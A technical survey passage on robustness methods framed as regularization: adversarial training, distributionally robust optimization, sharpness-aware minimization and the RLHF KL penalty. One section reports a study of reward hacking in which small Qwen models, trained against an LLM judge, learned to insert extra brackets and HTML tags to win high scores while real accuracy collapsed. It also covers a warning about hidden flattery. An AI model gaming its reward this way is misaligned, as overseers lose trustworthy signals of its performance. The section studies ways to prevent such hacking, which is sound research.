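Adversarial training on images usually limits the change in each pixel to $\varepsilon$, so the penalty is $\varepsilon$ times the sum of the absolute gradient entries. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) maximizes the linear approximation in one step by moving every pixel by $\varepsilon$ in the direction that raises the loss. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes several smaller steps and moves back into the ball whenever a step leaves it.

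PGD training still only approximates the worst case, as *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) stresses. Every shift it finds is in the allowed set, so the loss at that shift can't exceed the true maximum, but *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) points out that the loss isn't guaranteed to come close. Experiments therefore compare one approximation with another.

In *Characterizing Model Robustness via Natural Input Gradients*, Rodríguez-Muñoz, Wang and Torralba (2024) ran this comparison on ImageNet, a large set of labeled photographs. They trained one image classifier with the gradient penalty, using only unmodified images, and another with three-step PGD at a radius of 4/255 of the brightness range. The table gives the percentage of images each classifier got right under AutoAttack, a standard collection of attacks.

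| Attack radius | Ordinary training | Gradient penalty | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 84.19 | 77.78 | 77.20 |
| 1/255 | 0 | 72.04 | 72.46 |
| 2/255 | 0 | 66.20 | 67.38 |
| 4/255 | 0 | 51.58 | 56.12 |

The gap widens with the radius, as expected from a first-order approximation. It stayed below 10 points under a PGD attack at radii up to 32/255. The small gaps at 1/255 and 2/255 may overstate the penalty's performance, because adversarial training aimed at those radii might have done better. The penalty took 63% of the computing time of adversarial training.

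The penalty's success depended on the network's activation function, the nonlinear step between layers. The common ReLU has a kink where its gradient jumps, so no finite $h$ exists and the error bound above doesn't apply. With ReLU in a smaller network, the penalty barely improved robustness and badly hurt accuracy on clean images. After Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues switched to a smooth activation, the penalty came very close to matching adversarial training. *Scaleable input gradient regularization for adversarial robustness* (2019) had already described such a penalty as competitive, but Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues do not accept that any earlier version was competitive on ImageNet.

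*Adversarial Training Without Input Gradients via Low-Rank Householder Expansions* (Johnson and Rim, August 2026) tests a different local penalty, which finds a network's sensitive directions from which of its units are active, without computing input gradients. On MNIST, a small set of handwritten digits, the penalty matched 40-step PGD training for shifts of up to 1.2% of the image's length as a vector, with less than an eighth of the computation. This is weak evidence for the penalty, because an undefended network does nearly as well on such small shifts. At 1%, the undefended network classified 99.17% of the images correctly, compared with 99.27% for the penalty and 99.20% for PGD training. At 15%, the undefended network scored 17.5%, the penalty 60.3% and PGD training 76.0%. Full adversarial training still beats the local penalties at larger shifts, though on ImageNet the margin is small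 enough that a developer short of computing power might accept it.

Training can also make the approximation worse. FGSM training checks the loss only at the point where the linear formula puts the worst case, so it can produce a network whose loss is low there and high elsewhere in the ball. *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio* (2025) describes how accuracy on clean images then stays high while accuracy under attack falls to near zero. *SORA* (2026) tries to prevent this by using an estimate of the curvature to choose each step size.

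### Penalizing a change of answer

One can also ask that a small shift leave the model's answer unchanged, whether or not that answer is right. The TRADES objective, as *Reinforcement Learning Disrupts Gradient-Based Adversarial Optimization* (2026) sets it out, adds a consistency penalty to the ordinary loss:

$$\ell(f(x), y) + \beta \max_{\|\delta\| \le \varepsilon} D\big(f(x), f(x + \delta)\big).$$

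Here $f(x)$ gives the model's output probabilities and $D$ measures disagreement, typically with a KL divergence. Computing the penalty still requires searching for the worst shift, which a gradient penalty avoids.

The KL penalty also grows differently. A KL divergence is never negative and is zero when the output doesn't change, so its slope there is zero and the penalty for a small shift is proportional to the shift's square. Moving a 50/50 answer to 60/40 gives a penalty of 0.020, and moving it to 70/30 gives 0.087, about four times as much for twice the change. A confident wrong answer that never changes gets no penalty, so only the ordinary loss pushes the model toward correct answers.

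In reinforcement learning the perturbed object can be an observation, such as a robot's sensor reading. The attacker shifts what the policy observes, and the true state of the world stays the same. Let $J(\pi)$ be the policy's expected total reward, with each later step discounted by a factor $\gamma$, and let $\pi^{\mathrm{wc}}$ be the same policy acting under the worst attack. Andam, Bentahar and Hedabou (2026), in *A Unified and Constrained View of Regularization-Based Robust Reinforcement Learning*, prove that

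$$J(\pi) - J(\pi^{\mathrm{wc}}) \le \frac{2R_{\max}}{(1-\gamma)^2}\; \mathbb{E}_s\big[\mathrm{TV}(\pi, \pi^{\mathrm{wc}})\big].$$

$R_{\max}$ is the largest absolute reward in one step. $\mathrm{TV}$ is the total variation distance, the largest change the attack can make to the probability of any set of actions. The average runs over the states that the unattacked policy visits. In practice, $\sqrt{\mathrm{KL}/2}$ replaces the average distance, where KL is the average divergence, because it is never smaller than that distance. The resulting KL penalty compares the policy's behavior on true and altered observations, unlike the RLHF penalty, which compares the policy with an earlier model.

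The bound is very loose. With rewards between −1 and 1 and a typical $\gamma$ of 0.99, total reward lies between −100 and 100, so no attack can reduce it by more than 200. The bound multiplies the average distance by 20,000, so it is informative only when that distance is below 0.01.

Two existing regularizers use the value of actions instead. Radial penalizes a policy if the attack leads it to actions that are worse than its average, and WocaR-RL favors actions that keep their value under attack. Andam and colleagues derive an upper bound on the same gap for each regularizer, made up of the regularizer plus the divergence term. They offer this as the reason that adding a KL penalty to either method helps in practice. That explanation is only partial, because the divergence term bounds the gap by itself, and the proofs don't show that two terms work better than one.

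The combination did help in simulated robot tasks. Andam and colleagues tested each method against 2,328 attackers per task and recorded its lowest return across three families of attack. On the Walker2d task, adding the KL penalty to WocaR-RL raised the lowest return from 185 to 4,444 but reduced the return without an attack from 6,403 to 4,800.

They also treat robustness as a constraint. If $C(\pi)$ is one of their upper bounds and $\Delta$ is the largest loss from attack that the developer will tolerate, the problem becomes

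$$\max_\pi \min_{\lambda \ge 0} \; J(\pi) - \lambda\,(C(\pi) - \Delta).$$

Holding $\lambda$ fixed gives the ordinary penalized objective. The adaptive method instead raises $\lambda$ while the bound exceeds the tolerance and lowers it otherwise, much as early RLHF work adjusted $\beta$ to keep the KL divergence near a target. For the KL penalty alone, the adaptive weight raised the lowest return under attack from 401 to 3,866 on Walker2d and from 3,796 to 4,802 on HalfCheetah. On Hopper, that return fell slightly, from 1,129 to 1,074.

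The theorem's guarantee doesn't apply to these returns, because the implementation estimates $R_{\max}$ from observed rewards, drops one term of the bound and rescales the gradients. Andam and colleagues also report, for each method, the agent that did best under attack, so the figures are closer to best cases than to typical ones.

### Perturbed weights

Sharpness-aware minimization (SAM) looks for model weights whose loss stays low when the weights themselves shift:

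$$\min_\theta \max_{\|e\|_2 \le \rho} L(\theta + e) \approx \min_\theta \; L(\theta) + \rho\,\|\nabla_\theta L(\theta)\|_2.$$

Each update moves the weights a distance $\rho$ in the direction that raises the loss fastest, computes the gradient there, and applies it to the original weights. The motive is an old observation that models tend to perform better on new data at flat minima, where small changes in the weights barely raise the loss. The method is not meant to defend against an attacker who edits the weights.

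The gradient penalty measures flatness only indirectly. The losses $50w^2$ and $0.5w^2$ both have a minimum at $w = 0$. Shifting $w$ by 0.1 from there raises the first loss by 0.5 and the second by 0.005, yet both gradients are zero at the minimum. At $w = 0.1$, the gradients are 10 and 0.1. The penalty therefore favors the flat minimum only because $w$ is rarely exactly at the minimum during noisy training.

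*Fix the Loss, Not the Radius* (2026) changes the set of perturbations to target curvature. It chooses the length of each shift so that the first-order increase in the loss is always the same. Because that term is constant, it doesn't affect training, and the leading term that does is the curvature along the shift.

Another penalty arises when the adversary maximizes the loss $L$ minus $\|e\|^2/2c$, where $e$ is the shift. The maximizing shift is approximately $c\nabla L$, and the penalty is $\tfrac{c}{2}\|\nabla L\|^2$, which is proportional to the squared gradient norm.

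### Flat optima and reward hacking

Reward hacking means raising the proxy reward by exploiting its errors. Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, try to prevent it with a penalty on the squared gradient of the expected proxy reward $J$ with respect to the policy's weights $\phi$:

$$\max_\phi \; J(\phi) - \gamma\,\|\nabla_\phi J(\phi)\|^2.$$

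Here $\gamma$ is the strength of the penalty. To avoid second derivatives, the method computes the gradient twice, once at the current weights and once after a small step of $\varepsilon$ times the gradient in the direction that lowers the reward. The math experiments set both $\gamma$ and $\varepsilon$ to 0.001. With these values, the update in the pseudocode is the gradient at the shifted weights, which makes it a SAM step whose length varies with the gradient.

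The argument linking this to reward accuracy has three steps. Gradient regularization favors flat maxima in the space of weights. For a policy that adds Gaussian noise to a continuous action, and a smooth proxy reward, a flat maximum limits how often the policy produces "sharp" pairs, meaning two actions within a distance $\delta$ whose proxy rewards differ by more than $K$. Finally, if the true reward changes by at most $L$ per unit of distance, and $K > L\delta$, the proxy must be wrong about every sharp pair. Its excess prediction loss on human comparisons is then at least

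$$2\,\big(\sigma(K) - \sigma(L\delta)\big)^2 \, P(\text{sharp pair}),$$

where $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which turns a difference in reward into a probability of preference. If $K = 2$, $L\delta = 0.5$ and 10% of pairs are sharp, the excess loss is at least 0.013.

This shows that sharpness implies error, but not that flatness implies accuracy, since removing sharp pairs lowers the minimum possible error without limiting the maximum. The proof also needs a distance between actions, which is hard to define for text, and Ackermann and colleagues acknowledge that language models don't meet its assumptions. Support for the method is therefore mostly experimental.

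In the experiments, Qwen 2.5 models were trained on two kinds of task. On AlpacaFarm, a set of general instructions, GPT-4.1 Nano supplied the preferences for the reward model and later compared the trained model's responses with reference responses. On GSM8K, a set of school math problems, the reward came either from a rule that checks the answer or from a small language model acting as judge. AlpacaFarm results are win rates and GSM8K results are accuracies, both in percent.

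| Task | Model size | No penalty | KL penalty | Gradient penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaFarm | 0.5B | 12.8 | 16.9 | 18.5 |
| AlpacaFarm | 1.5B | 21.7 | 27.6 | 29.2 |
| AlpacaFarm | 3B | 44.2 | 52.8 | 59.2 |
| GSM8K, rule | 0.5B | 52.1 | 44.2 | 56.2 |
| GSM8K, rule | 1.5B | 72.9 | 72.4 | 75.7 |
| GSM8K, judge | 0.5B | 20.7 | 24.2 | 41.0 |
| GSM8K, judge | 1.5B | 1.9 | 55.5 | 67.8 |

The judge results show hacking most clearly. Without a penalty, the 0.5B model learned to add extra brackets and new HTML tags, which the judge scored highly while real accuracy collapsed. The gradient norm rose as the hacking began. With a rule-based reward on MATH, a harder problem set, accuracy was 57.6% with the gradient penalty and 54.8% without it. On the hardest fifth of the questions, the unpenalized model peaked early at 15.2% and ended at 14.3%, while the penalized model reached 16.2%.

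The gradient penalty beats the KL penalty in every row, but the comparison is less fair than it looks. Ackermann and colleagues tuned the strength of the KL penalty on AlpacaFarm but reused a conservative value in the math experiments. The 3B model shows the largest gap on AlpacaFarm, but that result appears to rest on a single run and a search over only two KL strengths. All the models are also far smaller than the ones developers deploy.

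In a separate experiment that isolates the effect of the training path, objectives with the same optimum produced quite different policies. On a summarization task, with a larger reward model standing in for the true reward, Ackermann and colleagues kept the KL penalty but periodically reset its reference to the current policy. In theory, if every stage converges, $i$ stages at strength $\beta$ end at the same policy as one run at $\beta/i$. But resets gave a 1B model a win rate of 78.1%, compared with 62.2% for a tuned fixed penalty, and neither weakening the penalty from the start nor reducing it on a schedule closed the gap. They attribute this to flatter optima, because the gradient norm, the sharpness and the reward model's error eventually fell together within each stage.

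Ackermann and colleagues warn that the method could backfire if the proxy has maxima that are flat but wrong. A reward model that overrates every form of flattery might have such a maximum, and the gradient norm could then stay low while the policy learned to flatter.

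## Reweighted training data becomes a variance penalty or exponential weights

The adversaries so far have mostly changed the examples themselves. In a KL or chi-squared ball around a training set, the adversary can change only the weight of each example, so the resulting penalty depends only on how the losses are spread out.

Let $w_i$ be the weight of example $i$ relative to its ordinary weight, so an example with $w_i = 2$ counts double. The $n$ weights average 1. The adversary chooses the allowed weights that maximize $\frac{1}{n}\sum_i w_i \ell_i$, where $\ell_i$ is the loss on example $i$.

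### A budget for changing the weights

A chi-squared ball limits the average squared change in the weights, $\frac{1}{n}\sum_i (w_i - 1)^2$, to $\rho$. The changes sum to zero, so subtracting the mean loss $\bar\ell$ from every loss makes no difference to what the adversary gains:

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_i w_i \ell_i - \bar\ell = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i (w_i - 1)(\ell_i - \bar\ell) \le \sqrt{\rho V}.$$

Kuhn and colleagues prove this chi-squared bound, where $V$ is the variance of the losses. It follows from the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality. The two sides are equal when each weight differs from 1 in proportion to its loss's distance from the mean, $w_i = 1 + \sqrt{\rho/V}\,(\ell_i - \bar\ell)$.

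Suppose four examples have losses of 1, 1, 1 and 5, with a mean of 2 and a variance of 3. With $\rho = 0.12$, the factor $\sqrt{\rho/V}$ is 0.2. The weights become 0.8 for each example with loss 1 and 1.6 for the example with loss 5, so the weighted mean loss is 2.6, up from 2.

The formula stops being exact when it gives an example a negative weight, which a probability distribution cannot have. This happens when $\rho$ exceeds $V/(\bar\ell - \ell_{\min})^2$, where $\ell_{\min}$ is the smallest loss. For the losses above, the limit is 3, and at $\rho = 3$ the hardest example has all the weight. Losses of 1, 5, 5 and 5 also have a variance of 3, but their limit is only 1/3 because the easy example is much further below the mean.

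Beyond the limit, a variance penalty can favor a model with higher losses. At $\rho = 3$, the losses 1, 5, 5 and 5 have a penalized score of 4 + 3 = 7. Raising the first loss to 5 removes all the variance and lowers the score to 5. The true worst-case loss is 5 in both cases, because the adversary puts no weight on the first example when its loss is 1.

*Variance-based regularization with convex objectives* (Duchi and Namkoong, 2016) bounds the formula's error. If the losses span a range $M$, the formula is exact whenever $V \ge \rho M^2$, and otherwise too high by at most $\rho M$. Gao and colleagues credit Gotoh and co-authors (2015) and Lam (2016) with earlier proofs that the two objectives agree to first order.

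In this case the robust problem is easier to solve than the variance-penalized one. If every loss is convex in the model's parameters, so is the worst weighted average, and every local minimum of a convex objective is global. A variance penalty is generally not convex, which Duchi and Namkoong think is why Maurer and Pontil's earlier proposal to penalize variance directly found little use.

### What the variance penalty guarantees

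A model's average loss on $n$ examples typically differs from its average over the whole population by an amount of order $1/\sqrt{n}$, and by more if its losses vary a lot. Duchi and Namkoong shrink $\rho$ in proportion to $1/n$, which makes the penalty about the size of this sampling error. With high probability, the population loss then exceeds the worst-case training loss by at most a term of order $1/n$. For linear models with losses between 0 and $M$, the robust solution $\hat\theta$ satisfies

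$$R(\hat\theta) \le \min_\theta \left\{ R(\theta) + 2\sqrt{\rho\,\mathrm{Var}(\theta)} \right\} + 5.5\,M\rho,$$

where $R$ is the population loss and $\mathrm{Var}$ is the population variance of the loss. If some model has both a low loss and a low variance, the trained model must be nearly as good. For the bound to hold with high probability, however, $\rho n$ has to be larger than some multiple of $d \log n$, where $d$ is the number of features. This version is therefore uninformative when there are more features than examples.

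Duchi and Namkoong construct a problem in which the penalty clearly helps: estimating the median of a variable that is 0 with probability $1/\sqrt{n}$ and otherwise −1 or 1 with equal probability. The true median is 0, but with 20 or more examples, ordinary training has at least an 8.8% chance of an excess loss of $1/\sqrt{n}$ or more. The robust estimate's excess loss is at most $45 \log n / n$ with probability at least $1 - 4/n$. This bound is smaller than $1/\sqrt{n}$ only above about 330,000 examples, though the estimate may do better than its bound.

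On real data, the benefit went mainly to rare classes. One task was to predict whether HIV-1 cuts a protein at a given point, using 6,590 examples, 1,360 of them positive. Over 50 random splits, raising $\rho$ from 0 to about 3.4 cut the average test error on positives from 18.79% to 14.65%, while the error on negatives rose from 3.17% to 3.32%. In a set of Reuters news articles, a $\rho$ of about 2.5 raised recall on economics articles from 67.6% to 76.8% and lowered precision from 89.0% to 86.6%.

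The theorem doesn't explain these gains, because it assumes that $\rho$ is at most 2 and it bounds the average loss. On the HIV task, the average logistic loss on test data rose from 0.171 to 0.303, and Duchi and Namkoong say they cannot explain why errors on the rare class fell at the same time.

### Exponential weights and tail averages

Now let the adversary choose any distribution $Q$ over the training examples, at a price of $\tau$ times its KL divergence from the nominal distribution $P_0$. The price $\tau$ is known as the temperature. Let $Q^*$ be the distribution that multiplies each example's probability by $\exp(\ell_i/\tau)$ and rescales the results to sum to one. Writing out the definition of the KL divergence gives

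$$\mathbb{E}_Q[\ell] - \tau\,\mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,P_0) = \tau \log \mathbb{E}_{P_0}\big[e^{\ell/\tau}\big] - \tau\,\mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,Q^*).$$

Only the last term depends on $Q$, so the adversary chooses $Q^*$, which makes that term zero. The objective becomes $\tau$ times the log of the average exponentiated loss. Statisticians call the reweighting that produces $Q^*$ exponential tilting. Some robust methods for preference data apply it to comparisons between responses.

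For the losses 1, 1, 1 and 5 at a temperature of 2, the easy examples get a weight of 0.39 each and the hard one gets 2.84. The reweighted mean is 3.845, the KL penalty is 0.936, and the difference is about 2.91. The reweighted distribution has a KL divergence of 0.468 from the original, so a hard KL constraint with that radius would produce the same weights.

Exponential weights are always positive, so the problem with negative weights doesn't arise. At high temperatures $\tau$, the objective is close to $\bar\ell + V/2\tau$, which is again the mean loss plus a variance penalty. At $\tau = 20$, the approximation gives 2.075 and the exact value is 2.077. As the temperature falls toward zero, the objective approaches the largest single loss.

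A third kind of ambiguity set caps each weight at $1/\alpha$. The adversary then gives the maximum weight to the highest losses until it runs out, and the worst case is the average over the worst fraction $\alpha$ of the examples. This average is called the conditional value at risk (CVaR). With $\alpha = 0.5$, the loss of 5 gets a weight of 2, the other three examples share the remaining 2, and the worst case is (10 + 2)/4 = 3. One can also compute it without searching over weights, by minimizing over a single threshold $c$:

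$$\min_c \; c + \frac{1}{\alpha}\,\mathbb{E}_{P_0}[\max(0, \ell - c)].$$

Examples with losses below the best threshold have no effect on training until their losses rise above it.

### Classification errors keep their ranking

Duchi and Namkoong's ball shrinks as data accumulates, so it protects against an unlucky sample but not against a change in the population. Hu, Niu and colleagues (2016), in *Does Distributionally Robust Supervised Learning Give Robust Classifiers?*, kept the radius fixed to represent such a change. They found that for classification the robust problem can select the same classifier as ordinary training.

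A classifier is either right or wrong about each example, so the adversary's best strategy is to shift weight from correct answers to mistakes. The worst-case error therefore depends only on the ordinary error rate $e$. For a chi-squared ball it is $e + \sqrt{\rho e(1-e)}$, capped at 1. With $\rho = 0.5$, an error rate of 10% becomes 31% and an error rate of 20% becomes 48%, so the classifier with fewer errors still has the lower worst-case error. Hu and colleagues prove that the ranking stays the same for every ball in a large family that includes KL, unless the ball is large enough for the adversary to put all the weight on mistakes. Classifiers for which it can do this all have a worst-case error of 1, so they tie.

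In *Boosted CVaR Classification*, Zhai, Dan and colleagues (2021) prove that minimizing the average error also minimizes the tail average. They avoid this by choosing among classifiers at random. Suppose three classifiers are each wrong about a different one of three examples. Each has a 100% error rate on its worst third of the data, but picking one at random for each prediction reduces that rate to 33%. Their method had better tail performance than single classifiers on four benchmark datasets.

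In practice, developers train on a smooth loss instead of the error count. Hu and colleagues show that any solution that robust training converges to also satisfies the optimality conditions of ordinary training with a steeper loss. For example, take exponential weights with $\tau = 1$. The exponential of the logistic loss at margin $m$ is $1 + e^{-m}$, so robust logistic training is ordinary training on the exponential loss $e^{-m}$. At a margin of −5, the logistic loss is about 5 and the exponential loss is about 148, so one mislabeled example can dominate training.

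With unlimited data and a model that can represent any function, robust training, like ordinary training, has a solution that picks the more probable label for every input. The two can differ when the model is limited, and experiments suggest that robust training usually does worse when they do. Hu and colleagues trained linear classifiers on eight datasets, with 50 random splits each and a KL radius of 0.5. Reweighting individual examples gave a higher test error than ordinary training on all eight.

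They then restricted the adversary to reweighting whole groups, such as classes, while keeping the mix of examples within each group fixed. For a chi-squared ball of moderate size, the worst-case error becomes

$$R + \sqrt{\rho \sum_z p_z (R_z - R)^2},$$

where $R$ is the overall error, and $R_z$ and $p_z$ are the error and the share of the data in group $z$. Two classifiers with the same overall error can now get different scores. Take two equally large groups and $\rho = 0.25$. A classifier with 10% error in both groups scores 0.10, while one with 0% and 20% scores 0.15.

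The table gives results for five of the datasets. Each cell shows the test error, then the worst-case error when the class proportions can shift, both in percent.

| Dataset | Ordinary training | Adversary reweights examples | Adversary reweights classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blood | 22.4, 62.3 | 26.7, 53.5 | 33.4, 36.7 |
| Adult | 15.3, 30.4 | 15.4, 30.4 | 18.7, 19.1 |
| Satimage | 25.2, 39.5 | 30.8, 47.9 | 32.2, 39.6 |
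| Letter | 14.3, 36.6 | 15.2, 34.7 | 19.3, 22.5 |
| MNIST | 10.0, 14.4 | 11.5, 15.9 | 12.7, 13.8 |

Reweighting classes lowered the worst-case error on seven of the eight datasets but usually raised ordinary error somewhat. The method works because someone specified in advance which shifts are plausible, so it offers no protection against a shift that does not align with the chosen groups.

### Networks that fit every training example

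*Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues, 2019) tested an extreme version of this idea on large neural networks. Its method, group DRO, minimizes the average loss in the worst group. Each training step multiplies a group's weight by the exponential of a small constant times that group's loss, so the weights are again exponential.

The groups are based on misleading shortcuts in the data. In Waterbirds, most waterbirds appear against water, and only 56 of the 4,795 training images show one on land. In CelebA, a set of celebrity photographs, the task is to recognize blond hair, and blond men are the rare group. In MultiNLI, which asks whether one sentence contradicts another, words such as "never" usually signal a contradiction, and the rare group consists of pairs that have such words but no contradiction.

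But these networks can fit every training example. When all the losses are close to zero, so is their variance, and the adversary gains almost nothing by reweighting them. Sagawa and colleagues therefore also tried regularization strong enough to prevent a perfect fit. One version raised the squared-norm penalty on the network's parameters from its default of 0.0001 to 1.0 for Waterbirds and 0.1 for CelebA. Another stopped training early. The table gives worst-group test accuracy in percent.

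| Dataset | Regularization | Ordinary training | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | Standard | 60.0 | 76.9 |
| Waterbirds | Strong norm penalty | 21.3 | 84.6 |
| Waterbirds | Early stopping | 6.7 | 86.0 |
| CelebA | Standard | 41.1 | 41.1 |
| CelebA | Strong norm penalty | 37.8 | 86.7 |
| CelebA | Early stopping | 25.0 | 88.3 |
| MultiNLI | Standard | 65.7 | 66.4 |
| MultiNLI | Early stopping | 66.0 | 77.7 |

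With standard regularization, group DRO made almost no difference on CelebA and MultiNLI. Sagawa and colleagues describe group DRO as giving no improvement in this setting, but it raised worst-group accuracy by 17 points on Waterbirds. With stronger regularization, it helped on all three datasets, although on MultiNLI early stopping worked and a larger norm penalty did not.

Strong regularization without group DRO mostly hurt performance on the worst group. A network that can't fit everything has to make errors somewhere, and ordinary training puts them in the smallest group because that raises the average loss least. Group DRO moves the errors to other groups. A norm penalty and a worst-group objective therefore can't replace each other here.

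On images, sampling every group equally often achieves much of group DRO's gain without an adversary. After tuning every method, Sagawa and colleagues found that equal sampling reached a worst-group accuracy of 88.0% on Waterbirds and 83.3% on CelebA, compared with 91.4% and 88.9% for group DRO. On MultiNLI, equal sampling reached only 64.8%, below ordinary training's 66.4%, while group DRO reached 77.7%. In a convex problem, some fixed set of weights always matches the robust solution. Sagawa and colleagues give a non-convex example in which the robust solution has a worst-group loss of 0.6 and every fixed weighting leads to a loss of 1.0.

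A low training loss is also less reliable evidence of a low test loss when a group is small. Adding $C/\sqrt{n_g}$ to each group's loss, where $n_g$ is the group's size and $C$ is a tuned constant, raised worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds from 84.6% to 90.5%. In ordinary training, this term would be a constant and have no effect. *Learning the Robustness Mechanism with Bilevel Optimization* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion in theory, with a generalization bound for group DRO that is limited by the smallest group.

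### Why the weights stop mattering

*Understanding Why Generalized Reweighting Does Not Improve Over ERM* (Zhai, Dan and colleagues, 2022) gives a general explanation for the failure under standard regularization. ERM, or empirical risk minimization, is ordinary training on the average loss. The paper proves its explanation for a broad class of methods, including any that repeatedly reweights the training examples. This covers both fixed weights and most forms of DRO.

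A linear model shows how the proof works. When it has more parameters than examples, many parameter settings can fit the data perfectly. Under squared loss, gradient descent changes the parameters only by adding multiples of the training inputs, however the examples are weighted. Suppose the inputs are (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0), the targets are 2 and 3, and training starts from zero. The third parameter stays at zero, so the only perfect fit that training can reach is (2, 3, 0). Reweighting the examples changes the speed and path of training but not the final parameters.

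With logistic loss, the parameters grow without bound, but their direction converges to the classifier with the largest minimum margin, again regardless of the weights. For squared loss, Zhai and colleagues extend the result to very wide neural networks, provided every example's weight converges to a positive value. They also show that weak regularization doesn't help, because if the regularized network's training loss falls below $\epsilon$, its predictions differ from those of ordinary training by at most order $\sqrt{\epsilon}$. In a test with six images of digits, ordinary training, fixed weights and group DRO all ended at the same parameters with a penalty strength of 0.1. At a strength of 10, they ended at different parameters, and the training loss no longer reached zero.

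The theorem fits the CelebA result well, but not the 17-point gain on Waterbirds, where both networks classified every training image correctly. The proof treats a network as nearly linear in its parameters throughout training, and Zhai and colleagues acknowledge that ordinary networks may behave differently. The proof also assumes that training never stops early. Zhai and colleagues doubt that early stopping is a general remedy, because two large comparisons on realistic distribution shifts found that robust methods rarely beat ordinary training even when training stopped early.

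Later work has kept the core result and looked for settings where it doesn't apply. *Contextures* (2025) restates the conclusion that reweighted and ordinary models end up too similar for reweighting to help. *Why Loss Re-weighting Works If You Stop Early* (2026) studies the training dynamics before the models become that similar. *Thumb on the Scale* (2025) finds that weights matter when developers retrain only a network's last layer, where the data often can't be fitted perfectly. The best weights then depend on the number of parameters relative to the amount of data, and they beat the usual weights based on class frequencies. Zhai and colleagues cite work showing that example weights affect the final linear classifier if the loss falls off as a power of the margin instead of exponentially.

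Fine-tuned language models can also need strong regularization. *STaR-DRO* (2026) reweights groups while fine-tuning the small language model Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct and reports the best results with a strong norm penalty. Strengthening the penalty narrowed the range of validation losses across groups from 0.22–0.34 to 0.21–0.29. The paper describes this as roughly halving the spread, but by these figures the spread fell by about a third. Models that generate text or images may depend less on added regularization when trained on large datasets because, as Sagawa and colleagues note, they generally can't reach zero training loss and so have to trade one group's loss against another's even without it.

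## The KL penalty in reinforcement learning as protection against a worst-case reward

The exponential weights in DRO come from an adversary that changes the data distribution subject to a KL penalty. In RLHF, the KL penalty applies to the policy instead, and the corresponding adversary changes the rewards. A KL-penalized policy maximizes its worst-case expected reward over a set of altered rewards, and that set has a short formula.

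### From a penalty to a limit on reward errors

The derivation follows Brekelmans and colleagues, except that they write the penalty coefficient as $1/\beta$. Here it stays $\beta$, as in the RLHF objective. For a single prompt, that objective is

$$\sum_y \pi(y)\,\hat r(y) - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}).$$

Let $\Delta(y)$ be the amount by which the adversary lowers the reward for response $y$. A negative value raises the reward. The convex conjugate turns the penalty into a maximum over these reductions:

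$$\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) = \max_\Delta \left\{ \sum_y \pi(y)\Delta(y) - \beta\Big(\sum_y \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\,e^{\Delta(y)/\beta} - 1\Big) \right\}.$$

The first sum is the expected reward the adversary removes, and the rest penalizes the adversary for removing it. This penalty grows exponentially with the size of a reduction, and it grows faster for responses that are more likely under the reference policy.

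Setting the derivative with respect to $\Delta(y)$ to zero gives $\pi(y) = \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\,e^{\Delta(y)/\beta}$, so the worst reduction is

$$\Delta^*(y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)}.$$

The adversary lowers the reward for responses that training has made more likely and raises it for responses that training has made less likely.

At $\Delta^*$ the price is zero, because the terms $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\,e^{\Delta^*(y)/\beta}$ are just the policy's probabilities, which sum to 1. One can therefore replace the price with a limit that rules out any reduction with a positive price:

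$$\sum_y \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\,e^{\Delta(y)/\beta} \le 1.$$

The adversary can still choose $\Delta^*$, which removes exactly $\beta\,\mathrm{KL}$ of reward. It can't remove more, because the reward removed never exceeds $\beta\,\mathrm{KL}$ plus the penalty on its choice of $\Delta$, and the limit keeps that penalty at or below zero. So the worst expected reward under this limit equals the penalized objective for every policy, including a suboptimal one from a network whose training stopped early.

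The limit depends on the reference policy and on $\beta$, but not on the policy being trained. *Twice regularized MDPs and the equivalence between robustness and regularization* (Derman, Geist and Mannor, 2021) instead caps each response's reduction separately at $\Delta^*(y)$, so its set changes with the policy. For any given policy, this set lies inside the one above and has the same worst case.

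The same derivation covers an entropy bonus, which rewards a policy for being random. If the reference policy gives all $n$ responses equal probability, the KL divergence is $\log n$ minus the policy's entropy. The constant $\log n$ does not affect the best policy, though it changes the implied adversary.

### An example with two responses

Suppose the proxy reward is 1 for response A and 0 for response B, the reference policy gives each a probability of 0.5, and $\beta = 1$. The best penalized policy gives A with probability $e/(e+1) = 0.731$ and B with probability 0.269. The worst-case change subtracts $\log(0.731/0.5) = 0.380$ from A's reward and $\log(0.269/0.5) = -0.620$ from B's, so both altered rewards are 0.620. The penalized objective has the same value, because the expected proxy reward minus the KL divergence is $0.731 - 0.111 = 0.620$.

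The table compares this policy with two others. Each pair of numbers gives the figure for A and then for B.

| Policy | Worst reductions | Altered rewards | Worst expected reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5, 0.5 | 0, 0 | 1, 0 | 0.500 |
| 0.731, 0.269 | 0.380, −0.620 | 0.620, 0.620 | 0.620 |
| 0.9, 0.1 | 0.588, −1.609 | 0.412, 1.609 | 0.532 |

The altered rewards for A and B are equal only under the best policy. Every policy earns 0.620 with those equal rewards, so no policy can guarantee more. Under the 90/10 policy, B is worth more than A after the adversary's changes, so giving B more often would raise the worst-case reward.

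The same thing happens with any number of responses. The best policy is $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\,e^{\hat r(y)/\beta}/Z$, where $Z$ makes the probabilities sum to 1. Substituting it into the formula for the worst reduction gives $\Delta^*(y) = \hat r(y) - \beta\log Z$, so every response has the same altered reward, $\beta \log Z$. Ortega and Lee (2014) point out in *An Adversarial Interpretation of Information-Theoretic Bounded Rationality* that this indifference between responses is a defining property of a Nash equilibrium, a pair of strategies in which neither player can gain by changing only their own.

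A smaller coefficient limits the adversary to smaller reductions. With $\beta = 0.1$, the best policy gives A 99.995% of the time and the worst reduction for A is 0.069. The guaranteed reward rises to 0.931, but the guarantee covers a much smaller set of errors.

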